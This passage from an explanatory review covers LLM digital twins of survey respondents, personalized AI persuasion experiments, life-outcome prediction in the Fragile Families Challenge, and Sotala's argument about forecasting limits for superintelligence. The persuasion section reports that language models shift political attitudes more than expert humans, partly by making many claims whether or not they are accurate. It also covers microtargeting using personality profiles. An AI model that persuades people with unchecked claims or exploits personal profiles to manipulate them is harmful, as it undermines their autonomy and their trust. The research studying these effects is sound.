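The distances in the Columbia column are hard to interpret because people's answers contain some chance variation that no twin can reproduce. Two twins built on the same language model will therefore tend to be closer to each other than to any person, even if both use the personal data well. The same bias works against Park's twins, which makes their result more convincing.

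The Columbia twins also varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a failure, but by the formula above, the most accurate twins vary only r times as much as people. Twins that replace a sample of respondents should vary as much as the respondents, so unless the correlation is perfect, the same twins can't both predict individuals most accurately and stand in for a sample. The chess models posed a similar problem, since always predicting a player's most common move gives the most correct predictions but not the most lifelike games.

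Compared with the people they copied, the Columbia twins were more likely to think that others are fair and can be trusted. They also accepted algorithmic hiring more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. These ideological biases are not simply political. Park and colleagues checked only for a liberal or conservative lean, so their result doesn't rule them out.

Excessive rationality has been the hardest flaw to remove. One question in Twin-2K-500 describes a flu that kills 10 percent of those who catch it and a vaccine that kills 5 percent. About 45 percent of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4 percent of their twins. Experimenters could use a misleading figure to sway people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but 98.8 percent of twins gave the correct number, 54. Twins sometimes reproduce a human bias, perhaps because the language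 model was trained on descriptions of it. In the mega-study, they tended strongly to stick with the default option in a classic experiment, but showed no such tendency in a newly designed one.

Twins can also mislead researchers who use them to plan experiments. In five experiments, Park's twins given demographics overestimated effect sizes by a median factor of 8.2, and those given interviews and surveys by 4.9. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on an estimate 4.9 times too large would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

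### Centaur and Psych-201

Another approach is to train the language model itself on human choices. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) did this with transcripts of psychology experiments. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that the training data contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, and that the resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts the choices of new participants better and generalizes to new tasks. Centaur mainly models how people behave in experiments, and unlike a twin, it does not depend on a long personal history.

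Critics dispute the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because Centaur specifies no mechanism by which people reach their choices. Centaur would probably fit any data with regular patterns, including data that don't come from humans, so, as with the flexible economic models in the first section, a good fit is weak evidence that the model has captured anything specific to human minds.

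Part of the evidence for Centaur comes from a task in which people choose between options whose chances of reward keep changing. Some people mostly repeat choices that were rewarded, while others plan using what they know about how the task works. When Centaur did the task itself, the mix of strategies across its runs was similar to the mix across people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that the task has no simple human score for comparison, such as a share of correct answers, and uses a learning model fitted to people's choices as a substitute. The match in strategies is for the whole population, so it doesn't show that Centaur can predict which strategy a given person will use.

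Peng and colleagues tried building their twins on Centaur, but it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest the reason may be the older language model Centaur is based on or the format of their questions.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether information about participants improves predictions of their choices. They assembled Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Before each transcript, they gave the model a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers, where available. This had practically no effect on predictions of individual responses (d = −0.02 to 0.02, where d is the change divided by its standard deviation). Results were no better in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

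This is strong evidence about brief descriptions of people, but those descriptions contained much less information than a two-hour interview. The transcripts may also have made the descriptions redundant. Someone's first fifty choices in a gambling task probably predict the next choice better than their age does, just as recent moves helped Maia-3 without any information about the individual player.

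A finding from the same study may help explain why the twins are too rational. Developers first train language models to predict text, then train them further to be helpful and correct. Binz and colleagues found that this second stage makes models worse at predicting human responses, and that the loss has grown in newer models. The loss was largest in tasks involving language and reasoning. Most twins use models that have gone through this second stage, because these models follow instructions. Further training can also improve predictions, though. Centaur did better than its original model in tasks it had not seen before (d = 0.28).

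### Which personal information helps

A long personal record helps little if it is irrelevant to the question. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging 867 words per person, and had the models complete a personality questionnaire as those people. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions. For openness to experience, GPT-4 missed people's scores by 0.50 points on a five-point scale with the posts and 0.58 without them, while two smaller models missed by only 0.47 without posts.

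The models often beat the main baseline, which drew a score at random from the general population, but that baseline is easy to beat. If scores follow a normal curve, always guessing the average gives an error about 30 percent smaller than drawing at random. GPT-4's error was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter, so it seems to have rated nearly everyone as open. All four models were old or small by 2026 standards, and newer ones might extract more information from the posts.

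Answers to closely related questions are more useful. In *PersonaTwin*, Chen, Lalor and colleagues (2025) used data from more than 8,500 people who had written about four health topics, including trust in doctors and worries about medical visits. The twins wrote an answer on one topic, with or without being given the person's profile and real answers on the other three. The researchers then trained a small language model to estimate people's questionnaire scores from the text. The table shows how well these estimates correlated with the real scores for twins built on GPT-4o and Llama 3.

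| Source of the text | GPT-4o | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with no personal information | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Twin with profile | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Twin with profile and answers on the other topics | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| The person | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Most of the improvement came from the three related answers. The profile covered demographics, health behaviour and psychological traits, but added much less.

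Kinzinger and Hartmann report the highest correlations across people. They built twins of 500 participants in a German household panel, who answer hundreds of questions a year about work, family, health and daily life. On 183 questions they held back, the best accuracy was 78.8 percent and the best correlation was 0.590, three times that of the mega-study. These are the best results among 60 combinations of language model, amount of data and method. The kinds of questions used in the two studies probably also explain much of the difference. Panel questions cover many related facts of life, so a person's other answers often narrow down the missing one, whereas participants in the mega-study reacted to unfamiliar situations. More data improved the German twins, but with diminishing returns. Most of the benefit came from the most informative three-quarters of the questions.

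If relevance matters more than quantity, selecting the right answers should help. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tested this on the shopping task in Twin-2K-500, in which people decide whether to buy each of 40 products at a stated price. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model reads the shopping questions and proposes traits that might affect the choice.
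2. It finds each person's earlier answers that bear on each trait, and the program keeps only traits whose evidence improves predictions for a small training group.
3. The program tries out rules for when each trait should count and in which direction, and keeps the best.

The method kept seven of the hundreds of answers each person gave. Four show how easily someone spends money, and three show whether they avoid popular brands. The researchers tested the method on 30 new people and 20 new products, and scored each prediction against the choices people made on two occasions. A small OpenAI model was right 57.3 and 55.8 percent of the time when given all the earlier answers, and 62.3 and 62.6 percent when given the seven answers and the rule. Three other language models that read the full record did no better than the small model did with the seven answers and the rule.

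The method still fell far short of the 85 percent rate at which people repeated their own choices. Personal information also had no detectable benefit on questions about cognitive biases. And some of the gain may have come from the written rule for how to think about prices and brands, rather than from information about the individual.

### Data, model or person

Twins might not fully match their respondents because the data omit relevant information, because the language model uses the data poorly, or because people don't answer consistently. The studies let us partly separate these causes.

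Park and colleagues provide the clearest evidence about the language model. They also trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the survey questions. With the same interviews and survey answers as input, training raised its accuracy from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, so the untrained model had missed at least 6 points' worth of information in the personal data. Training with demographics alone gave only 62.2 percent, so accuracy also depended on the personal detail. With both training and personal detail, the model achieved 79 percent of the possible gain over predicting the most common answer.

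Deng and colleagues made a similar check by training a simple decision tree on the purchases of their 20 training participants. Using the two traits and facts about the products, the tree correctly predicted 68.5 percent of new choices, compared with 62.6 percent for the language model. Given the traits of the wrong people, it still predicted 65.2 percent, so the right traits added 3.3 percentage points. Even with the wrong traits, the tree beat the language model by 2.6 points, presumably because it had learned how people in general respond to products and prices.

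In the mega-study, the data seem to be a more serious limit. Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning program separately on each of 106 outcomes, using the same personal data and the real answers of up to 650 participants. The average correlation between its predictions and the real answers stayed below 0.29. A twin given no one's answers to the question did as well as the program trained on about 180 people. Since even a program trained on real answers predicted poorly, people's answers to hundreds of standard survey questions may contain little information about how they will react to something new. The correlation might keep rising with more participants, since 650 is few for a program using hundreds of facts about each, so the result is not a strict upper limit.

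Changing the language model made little difference in the same study. The team tried several others, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and got its best correlation, 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with random variation turned off. Park's better results came from a newer model, different data and different questions, so we can't tell from them which difference was responsible.

People's inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park's best prompted twins had a correlation of 0.64 with people's answers. A standard correction for inconsistency in both the people and the twins raises this to 0.74, but the corrected correlation would be 1 if inconsistency were the only problem. The mega-study's main comparisons don't include repeated answers to its new questions, so nobody can say how far a better twin could raise the correlation above 0.197.

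In the economic games, people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average. Predicting the average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, which left little room for improvement. The prompted twins did no better than this. The trained models reduced the error to about 0.24, but did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

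## Persuasion with and without knowledge of the target

People also use models of each other to change minds. Suppose a charity knows that one person on its mailing list is a nurse who votes Conservative and another is a student who doesn't vote. It could write each of them a different letter, but that is only worth doing if it raises more money than sending both the best general letter.

To measure how much personal information helps a persuader, researchers need to have the same persuader address people with and without it, and assign people to the two conditions at random. Many studies instead compare a persuader who has the information with a different persuader who lacks it, or compare messages that suit the recipient with messages meant for the opposite kind of person. Those mismatched messages may do worse than a general message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested charity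 appeals and found that falsely personalized messages consistently did worse than general ones, while correctly personalized messages did better than general ones in only one of two studies.

### Advertisements matched to personality

Interest in personal targeting grew when researchers learned to infer personality from online behaviour. According to *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, an algorithm given 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether advertisers could benefit from this. Facebook didn't let advertisers select people by personality, but it did let them select people by their likes, so the researchers used likes that were common among people with a certain trait, such as "Stargate"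 for introverts and "Making People Laugh" for extraverts. Their model of each person was very coarse, since they inferred one trait from one like.

The first campaign advertised a beauty retailer to 3.1 million women. Some advertisements were designed for introverts and others for extraverts, and both groups received both kinds. The second advertised a crossword app to 84,176 people, using advertisements designed for different levels of openness, the preference for novelty over convention. The table shows purchases or installations per 100,000 people reached.

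| Campaign and audience | Matching advertisement | Other advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty products, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

Matz and colleagues report that people who saw a matching advertisement were 1.54 times as likely to buy from the retailer, and 1.31 times as likely to install the app, as people who saw a mismatched one. But an advertiser who knew nothing about personality could show everyone whichever advertisement sold more overall. If the two audiences were the same size, showing everyone the introverts' advertisement would bring in 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people, and matching would bring in 15.1, only 11 percent more.

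Matching the advertisement to the audience's openness had no benefit for the crossword app. The advertisement designed for people low in openness did at least as well as the other one with both audiences, though its small lead among people high in openness could be chance. As with the risky offer in the first section, the same act can be best for both types.

A third campaign promoted a game to a mostly introverted audience. A message written for introverts brought in 15 percent more installations than the company's usual one. No extraverted audience saw either message, so the new one may have done better partly because it was more persuasive to people in general, though Matz and colleagues say they have evidence that this was not the whole explanation.

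Facebook's delivery of advertisements is another problem. *The A-B Test Deception* explains that advertising platforms use algorithms to choose who sees each advertisement, so two advertisements in the same test can reach different kinds of people. If a platform showed a lively advertisement mainly to richer extraverts and a calm one mainly to poorer extraverts, a difference in sales might be due to income rather than personality. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues accept that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but consider them unlikely to explain their own pattern of results. The size of the effect is still uncertain, because the researchers did not control who saw which advertisement.

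### Messages and debates

Language models make it easy to write a different message for every recipient. In an early experiment, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and had it write messages to persuade them on political issues. According to *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the messages were persuasive, but personalized ones did not do significantly better than generic ones.

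Salvi and colleagues studied debates instead. They recruited 820 people in the US and gave each a topic, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, and a side to argue. Each then debated a human or GPT-4 for ten minutes, in three rounds. In some debates the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

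The table compares the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view with the odds when they debated a human who had no personal information about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds | p |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | No significant change | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.3% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.7% | below 0.01 |

The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), has 900 participants and almost the same main result, an increase of 81.2 percent. That figure compares GPT-4 with people, so it does not measure how much the information helped GPT-4. To compare GPT-4 with and without the information, we can divide 1.817 by 1.213, which shows that the information made the odds of persuasion about 1.5 times as high. This would raise a 50 percent chance of being persuaded to 60 percent.

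That would be a substantial gain, but the estimate is very uncertain. A rough calculation from the reported confidence interval and p-values gives a range from about no change in the odds to slightly more than doubling them. People given the same information about their opponents did not become more persuasive.

### Personal information compared with other advantages

A much larger experiment measured the gain directly. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly decided whether to use information about the participant, and they did so in three ways:

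1. They put the participant's initial rating, and a written explanation of it, into the language model's prompt.
2. They trained language models on persuasive conversations, about half of which included this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and how much the participant trusted AI.
3. They had a second model choose among 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn by predicting which would be most persuasive, with or without all this information.

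On average, personal information increased persuasion by 0.43 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). The gain was similar for all three methods and never exceeded 1 point. The table compares this gain with the effects of other changes.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Using personal information | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
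| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.50 |

An average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so the 0.43 points gained from personal information were less than a twentieth of the effect. The gain is statistically clear only because the experiment was so large. It might still be worth having for a campaign that can talk to millions of people at almost no cost, but telling the model to use evidence would gain five times as much without any personal data.

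### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues had between 110 and 150 debates in each condition, too few to detect a gain as small as 0.43 points out of 100. Their results are compatible with a small benefit as well as a large one.

Hackenburg and Margetts found no significant gain from personalizing single messages, while the debates suggested a large one. The difference in format doesn't explain much of this, because advance information should be most useful to someone who writes a single message and can't learn from the recipient's replies. *Tailored Truths* (2025) found that a language model that only personalized its arguments in a debate was less persuasive than fixed written arguments. A system that combined personalization with statistics did best. Personalization may therefore make arguments less persuasive when it replaces evidence.

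The kind of information might matter more. Demographics barely help a language model predict someone's survey answers, so they probably don't help much in choosing an argument that will work. In the 2025 experiment, the persuader also received people's reasons for their views, which should be more useful, and the gain was still small. But participants could also give those reasons during the conversation, so a persuader without advance information could soon learn them.

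None of these persuaders had anything like the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used to build digital twins. Recent work is moving towards richer data. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) uses a person's past record to predict what will persuade them, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) studies a language model that adapts to hidden physiological signals. But predicting what will persuade someone is different from persuading them. To measure what a long personal history adds, researchers would have to give it to a persuader for a random half of the targets and withhold it for the rest.

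Studies also differ in what they count as persuasion. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* describes four experiments in which 440 to 804 people rated how persuasive political advertisements seemed. Tailored advertisements scored slightly higher. The paper cites a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, so the ratings explain about 17 percent of the variation in those outcomes. Readers can rate a message as more persuasive because it suits their taste, without changing their minds.

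*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* includes a measure closer to behaviour, the price people said they would pay for an iPhone. With an advertisement ChatGPT wrote for extraverts, that price rose by $33 for each standard deviation of extraversion. The corresponding figure for openness was $19, which could be chance (p = 0.085). These results show that some people respond better than others to a given advertisement, but as the crossword campaign illustrates, a seller might not earn more by using several advertisements than by showing everyone the best one.

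### Many arguments for a stranger

Language models can persuade people very effectively without detailed knowledge of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier language models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. The models moved people's political attitudes by 8.2 points more than members of the public did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and researched them in advance.

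The language models' main advantage seems to have been how much information they could provide. They averaged 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. After eight hours of coaching based on the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

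This limit cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion. After adjustment for the number of claims, human and AI persuaders did not clearly differ in persuasiveness. The evidence is not conclusive, because the limit also changed the length and speed of the messages. Claims didn't have to be true to be effective, since the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number.

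The experiments suggest why personal information might add so little, although they did not compare persuaders who knew more about their targets with persuaders who knew less. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that making more claims may increase the chance that a person hears the argument they are most receptive to. Suppose there are twelve arguments for a policy and each listener would be moved by only one of them. A persuader who has time for three and picks them at random has a 25 percent chance of including the right one, and knowing which one to use would raise that to 100 percent. A persuader who can present all twelve will include the right one anyway, so knowing which it is adds nothing.

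If this is correct, personal information should be most useful when the persuader can say very little. Researchers could test this by giving profiles to both the limited and the unlimited AI and comparing how much more persuasive each becomes. Hackenburg and Margetts's null result with single messages is some evidence against it, unless the demographic details were too crude to identify the right argument.

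The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In the final experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Claude Opus 4.6, which gave them facts about what individual donations achieve, raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The effect on political attitudes had also faded, from 12.9 to 1.9 points, five to ten months after the conversation.

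### Learning about the target during the conversation

A persuader who starts with no personal information can still learn from the other person's replies. In the debates and the 2025 experiment, both versions of the language model could do this. The reported gains therefore measure only what advance information added to what the conversation revealed, not how much the persuader gained by adapting to the replies.

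The benefit of conversation over a single message roughly indicates how much adapting to the target's replies helps, but overstates it. A seven-turn conversation usually contains more arguments than one 200-word message, and people may pay more attention to it. A fairer test would compare two persuaders that send the same amount of text over the same number of turns, one of which can't see the replies.

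Asking more questions does not seem to be enough. In the 2025 experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues prompted the language model either to draw out the participant's views before making any arguments or to connect the issue to the participant's moral values. Both prompts were less persuasive than simply instructing the model to be as persuasive as possible. In the 2026 experiments, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that these conversations were no more persuasive than the others, but the persuaders chose their own approach, so other differences may have affected the comparison.

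The second model that chose replies in the 2025 experiment may have done better at adapting. It read the conversation so far and predicted how much each possible reply would change the participant's mind. For open models, this added 2.32 points but only 1.15 claims per conversation. Across different prompts, each additional claim went with an increase of 0.30 points, so 1.15 claims would account for only about 0.35 points. Some of the rest may have come from choosing replies that suited the conversation, or replies that would have worked better on anyone.

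*Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, gives examples of successful adaptation. When one client objected that protests block traffic and bother his friends, the language model inferred that practical points would work better than principles, and explained what protests can achieve. In another case, it used the client's remark that he was a lab technician. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such adjustments succeed or whether a good general argument would have worked as well.

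Saying everything can also be a poor strategy. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), a persuader tries to change which proposal a target chooses by revealing some of nine pieces of information. The target has fixed values, and may like safety, dislike fast development and not care about public trust. A fact that attracts one target can therefore put off another. A persuader who reveals six pieces at random convinces a perfectly rational target only about 7.5 percent of the time, and revealing more or fewer at random works even less often. To do better, the persuader has to know or find out what the target values in order to decide what to leave out.

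## Predicting how lives turn out

A persuader has to predict how someone will react in the next few minutes. Social workers, landlords and judges try to predict what people will do, or what will happen to them, over months or years. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tested how well anyone can do this with an unusually large amount of information about each family.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that invited researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, using data from a long-running study of children. The children were born in large US cities around the year 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. In five rounds, from birth to age 9, interviewers questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, tested the children's vocabulary and observed their homes.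 The data contained 12,942 variables for 4,242 families, but about 73 percent of the entries were blank, partly because many questions applied only to some families. The organisers gave teams the outcomes for half of the families to train their models and held back the rest. They received valid entries from 160 teams.

These entries modeled life outcomes, not minds. A parent may lose a job because the employer has run out of money, whatever the parent believes or wants. So we can't infer from the results how well a detailed model of someone's mind would predict their next decision. The results do show how much thousands of facts about a person can improve predictions based on only a handful, and that applies in part to models of minds.

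### Thousands of variables against four

The organisers scored each entry by

**R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²**

where y is a family's real outcome, ŷ is the predicted one, ȳ is the average among the training families, and the sums run over families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The table gives the best score for each outcome, from Salganik and Edin (2024), in *The unpredictability of life outcomes*. The last column converts it into the reduction in typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

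| Outcome | How the study measured it | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | Share of eleven money problems the family had | 0.23 | 12% |
| Grades | Child's reported average in four subjects | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit | Child's agreement with four statements about working hard and finishing things | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | Family lost its home over unpaid rent or mortgage | 0.05 | 3% |
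| Job training | Main caregiver took part in some | 0.05 | 3% |
| Layoff | Employer laid off the main caregiver | 0.03 | 2% |

Grades run from 1 to 4. Predicting the average for every child gives a typical error of about 0.65 points, and the best entry reduced it to about 0.59.

Salganik and colleagues compared the entries with a simple regression on four variables that an expert chose. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was 9. The best entries were only somewhat more accurate than this benchmark, and many were less accurate. *Predicting Layoff among Fragile Families* reports that a model based on earlier social science research did not do much worse than the best data-science entry. Similarly, the digital twins of survey respondents were nearly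 as accurate with a few demographic facts as with hundreds of answers.

Different methods also led to much the same predictions. Rigobon, Jahani and colleagues (2019), in *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff*, combined several models according to how well each performed, while other teams chose a few variables by hand. Even the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the actual outcomes. Nearly every team made large errors on the same families, usually those with outcomes far from the average, such as very high or very low grades. Averaging the entries helped little because their errors were so similar.

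Among the outcomes that depend on a child's character, grades were easier to predict than outcomes that depend on employers and landlords. But grit, the most psychological of the six outcomes, was hardly more predictable than eviction. The grit score is based on four statements about the past four weeks, so inconsistent answers may explain some of the difficulty. The Challenge didn't measure how consistently children would answer if asked twice.

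### Two sources of error

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out why the predictions of grades had failed. They deliberately chose many children whose grades were far above or below what the best algorithm had predicted. They divide the average squared error of any prediction into two parts:

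**E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E(Y | X))²]**

Here X is everything recorded about a child, Y is the child's grade average, f(X) is the prediction, and E stands for an average. The first part is the irreducible error described in the first section, which occurs here because children with identical records get different grades. The second is the learning error, which comes from the gap between the model's prediction and the average grade of such children.

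Suppose three children have identical records but grade averages of 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 2.5 for each. Its average squared error is 0.92. The best possible model would predict 3 and still have an average squared error of 0.67, so that much of the error is irreducible. The other 0.25 is learning error, which more training data or a better method could remove.

Other facts about the three children might make their grades predictable. Lundberg and colleagues identify three reasons why the records might miss what mattered.

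First, something important may happen after the last measurement. Bella (a pseudonym) had an apparently happy childhood with two employed parents, and the algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.06. Then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella's average at 15 was 1.50. The algorithm predicted 3.15 for Charles, but he reported 1.75 because he had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. When his mother stopped this, his grades recovered.

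Second, the study may not have asked about something that was already present in the child's life. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning, and her grandparents gave her and her mother a home. Lola's average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04.

Third, the study's questions may have been too coarse. At age 9, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. In the later interview, she described physical fights and a mother who ignored her when she needed help and sometimes put her out of the house. The algorithm received the same answer from her as from children whose mothers were merely distant. It predicted an average of 2.71, and she got 1.25.

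Hennessey's case supports using finer models of people, but a detailed picture of Bella's mind at 9 would not have revealed that her father was going to die. We also can't tell from the stories how common each problem is. People who know how a life turned out can usually find an event that seems to explain it, and other children may have lost a parent without their grades falling. The researchers tried to limit their own hindsight by having each interview led by someone who didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades. They did not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

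### More facts or more people

Collecting more facts about each family should reduce irreducible error, but it can increase learning error. A set of 12,942 yes-or-no questions would have 2¹²⁹⁴² possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert narrowed the list to 1,000 variables, a model of only their separate and pairwise effects would have 500,500 quantities to estimate. The teams had grades for only 1,165 training children. Some entries fitted the training families almost perfectly, but their accuracy typically fell to near zero on new families. Like the chess models trained on too few games, they were detailed enough to fit chance patterns in the training data.

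Data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. To reduce both, researchers need more facts about each family and enough additional families to learn how those facts relate to outcomes.

National registers, which cover whole populations, could supply the people. *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens and colleagues, 2023) draws on such records and treats a life as a sequence of events, somewhat as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. A sequence preserves the order and timing of events, which a list of facts may lose. Lundberg and colleagues caution that the facts in administrative records may be less useful than those in surveys, and they consider it an open question how well such records can predict lives. A register might record the death of Bella's father, but probably not Charles's video games or the way Hennessey's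 mother treated her.

To compare a register model fairly with the Challenge entries, researchers would need to predict the same outcomes from equally old data. A model with data on last year's events should predict this year's events better than one whose records stopped six years ago, even if it doesn't distinguish between people any more finely.

Written text may capture more of what a person is like. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and reports that language models predicted cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. This suggests that a short sample of someone's thinking can be as predictive as a great deal of other data. But an essay shows cognitive ability more directly than it shows whether someone will be evicted or laid off. According to the paper,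 the result also may not hold for today's pupils.

### What a weak prediction is worth

A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. In the training data, 6 percent of families had experienced eviction, 21 percent a layoff, and 23 percent job training. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) points out that these different rates make R² hard to compare across the three outcomes. A rule that always predicts "no" for eviction would be right about 94 percent of the time but would never identify a family in need of help.

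Suppose a model's probabilities are accurate on average and its R² for eviction is 0.05. Families who are later evicted will have an average predicted probability of about 11 percent, and the others slightly under 6 percent. If emergency rent support is worth offering only to families with at least a 50 percent chance of eviction, the model will probably identify very few of them. If support is cheap enough to offer at 10 percent, the model could be valuable, because without it every family would be assigned a 6 percent chance and nobody would get help.

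A model's value also depends on how well people decide without it. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) that using an algorithm instead of judges for bail decisions could reduce the number of people in jail before trial by 40 percent without increasing crime. The estimate doesn't come from an experiment, but an algorithm could produce such a gain even with modest accuracy if it ranked defendants by risk better than judges do. Lundberg and colleagues therefore advise decision-makers to focus less on accuracy and more on whether predictions improve results.

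### How far ahead a better predictor could see

The Challenge measured what researchers could do in 2017. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala considers how much better than people a far more capable AI system could become at prediction. He responds to an argument, which he credits to Anderson and Lawrence, that the world's complexity limits what greater intelligence can achieve. Forecasters never measure the present perfectly, and small errors grow over time, so many kinds of prediction take exponentially more measurements to reach further ahead. Weather forecasting is the standard example, and Sotala thinks similar limits apply to predicting human societies.

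Suppose an error doubles at every step, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches 100. If the error at the start is e, the forecast lasts for

**n = log₂(100 / e)**

steps.

| Error at the start | Steps before the forecast is useless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.01 | 13.3 |
| 0.001 | 16.6 |

Each tenfold improvement in measurement precision adds only about 3.3 steps to the forecast horizon, because log₂ 10 is about 3.3. Doubling the original horizon takes measurements 100 times as precise, and tripling it takes 10,000 times the precision. If the forecaster gains precision by averaging independent measurements, making the error ten times smaller takes 100 times as many of them.

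Sotala accepts that such limits exist but denies that people are necessarily close to them. His main evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting political events. Its best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. They were not specialists in most of the subjects. In the first year, their average error on the project's scale was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others and 0.5 for random guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of 65 percent would have an error of about 0.25, and one who always gave it 57 percent would have an error of about 0.37.

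The superforecasters seem to have made better use of information similar to everyone else's, which in Lundberg and colleagues' terms means they had less learning error. They presumably didn't have measurements thousands of times more precise. This supports Sotala's point for forecasts up to about a year ahead. He notes that accuracy falls towards chance for political events three to five years away, so the evidence doesn't show that better reasoning would help much at that range.

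People may be further from the limit when they predict individual lives. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by Shanteau in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while parole officers, court judges, clinical psychologists and personnel selectors perform badly. Shanteau attributes much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who rejects a job applicant never learns how that person would have done. An AI system with better records of outcomes might learn things that these professionals can't. But feedback alone isn't enough, since the Challenge teams had outcomes for many families and still predicted poorly.

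Sotala also replies that a capable agent need not predict far ahead if it can observe and correct often. In the example, an agent with a starting error of 1 loses track after six or seven steps. If it measures again every three steps with the same crude instrument, its error never exceeds 8. To keep track for 30 steps on a single forecast, it would need a starting error of less than one ten-millionth.

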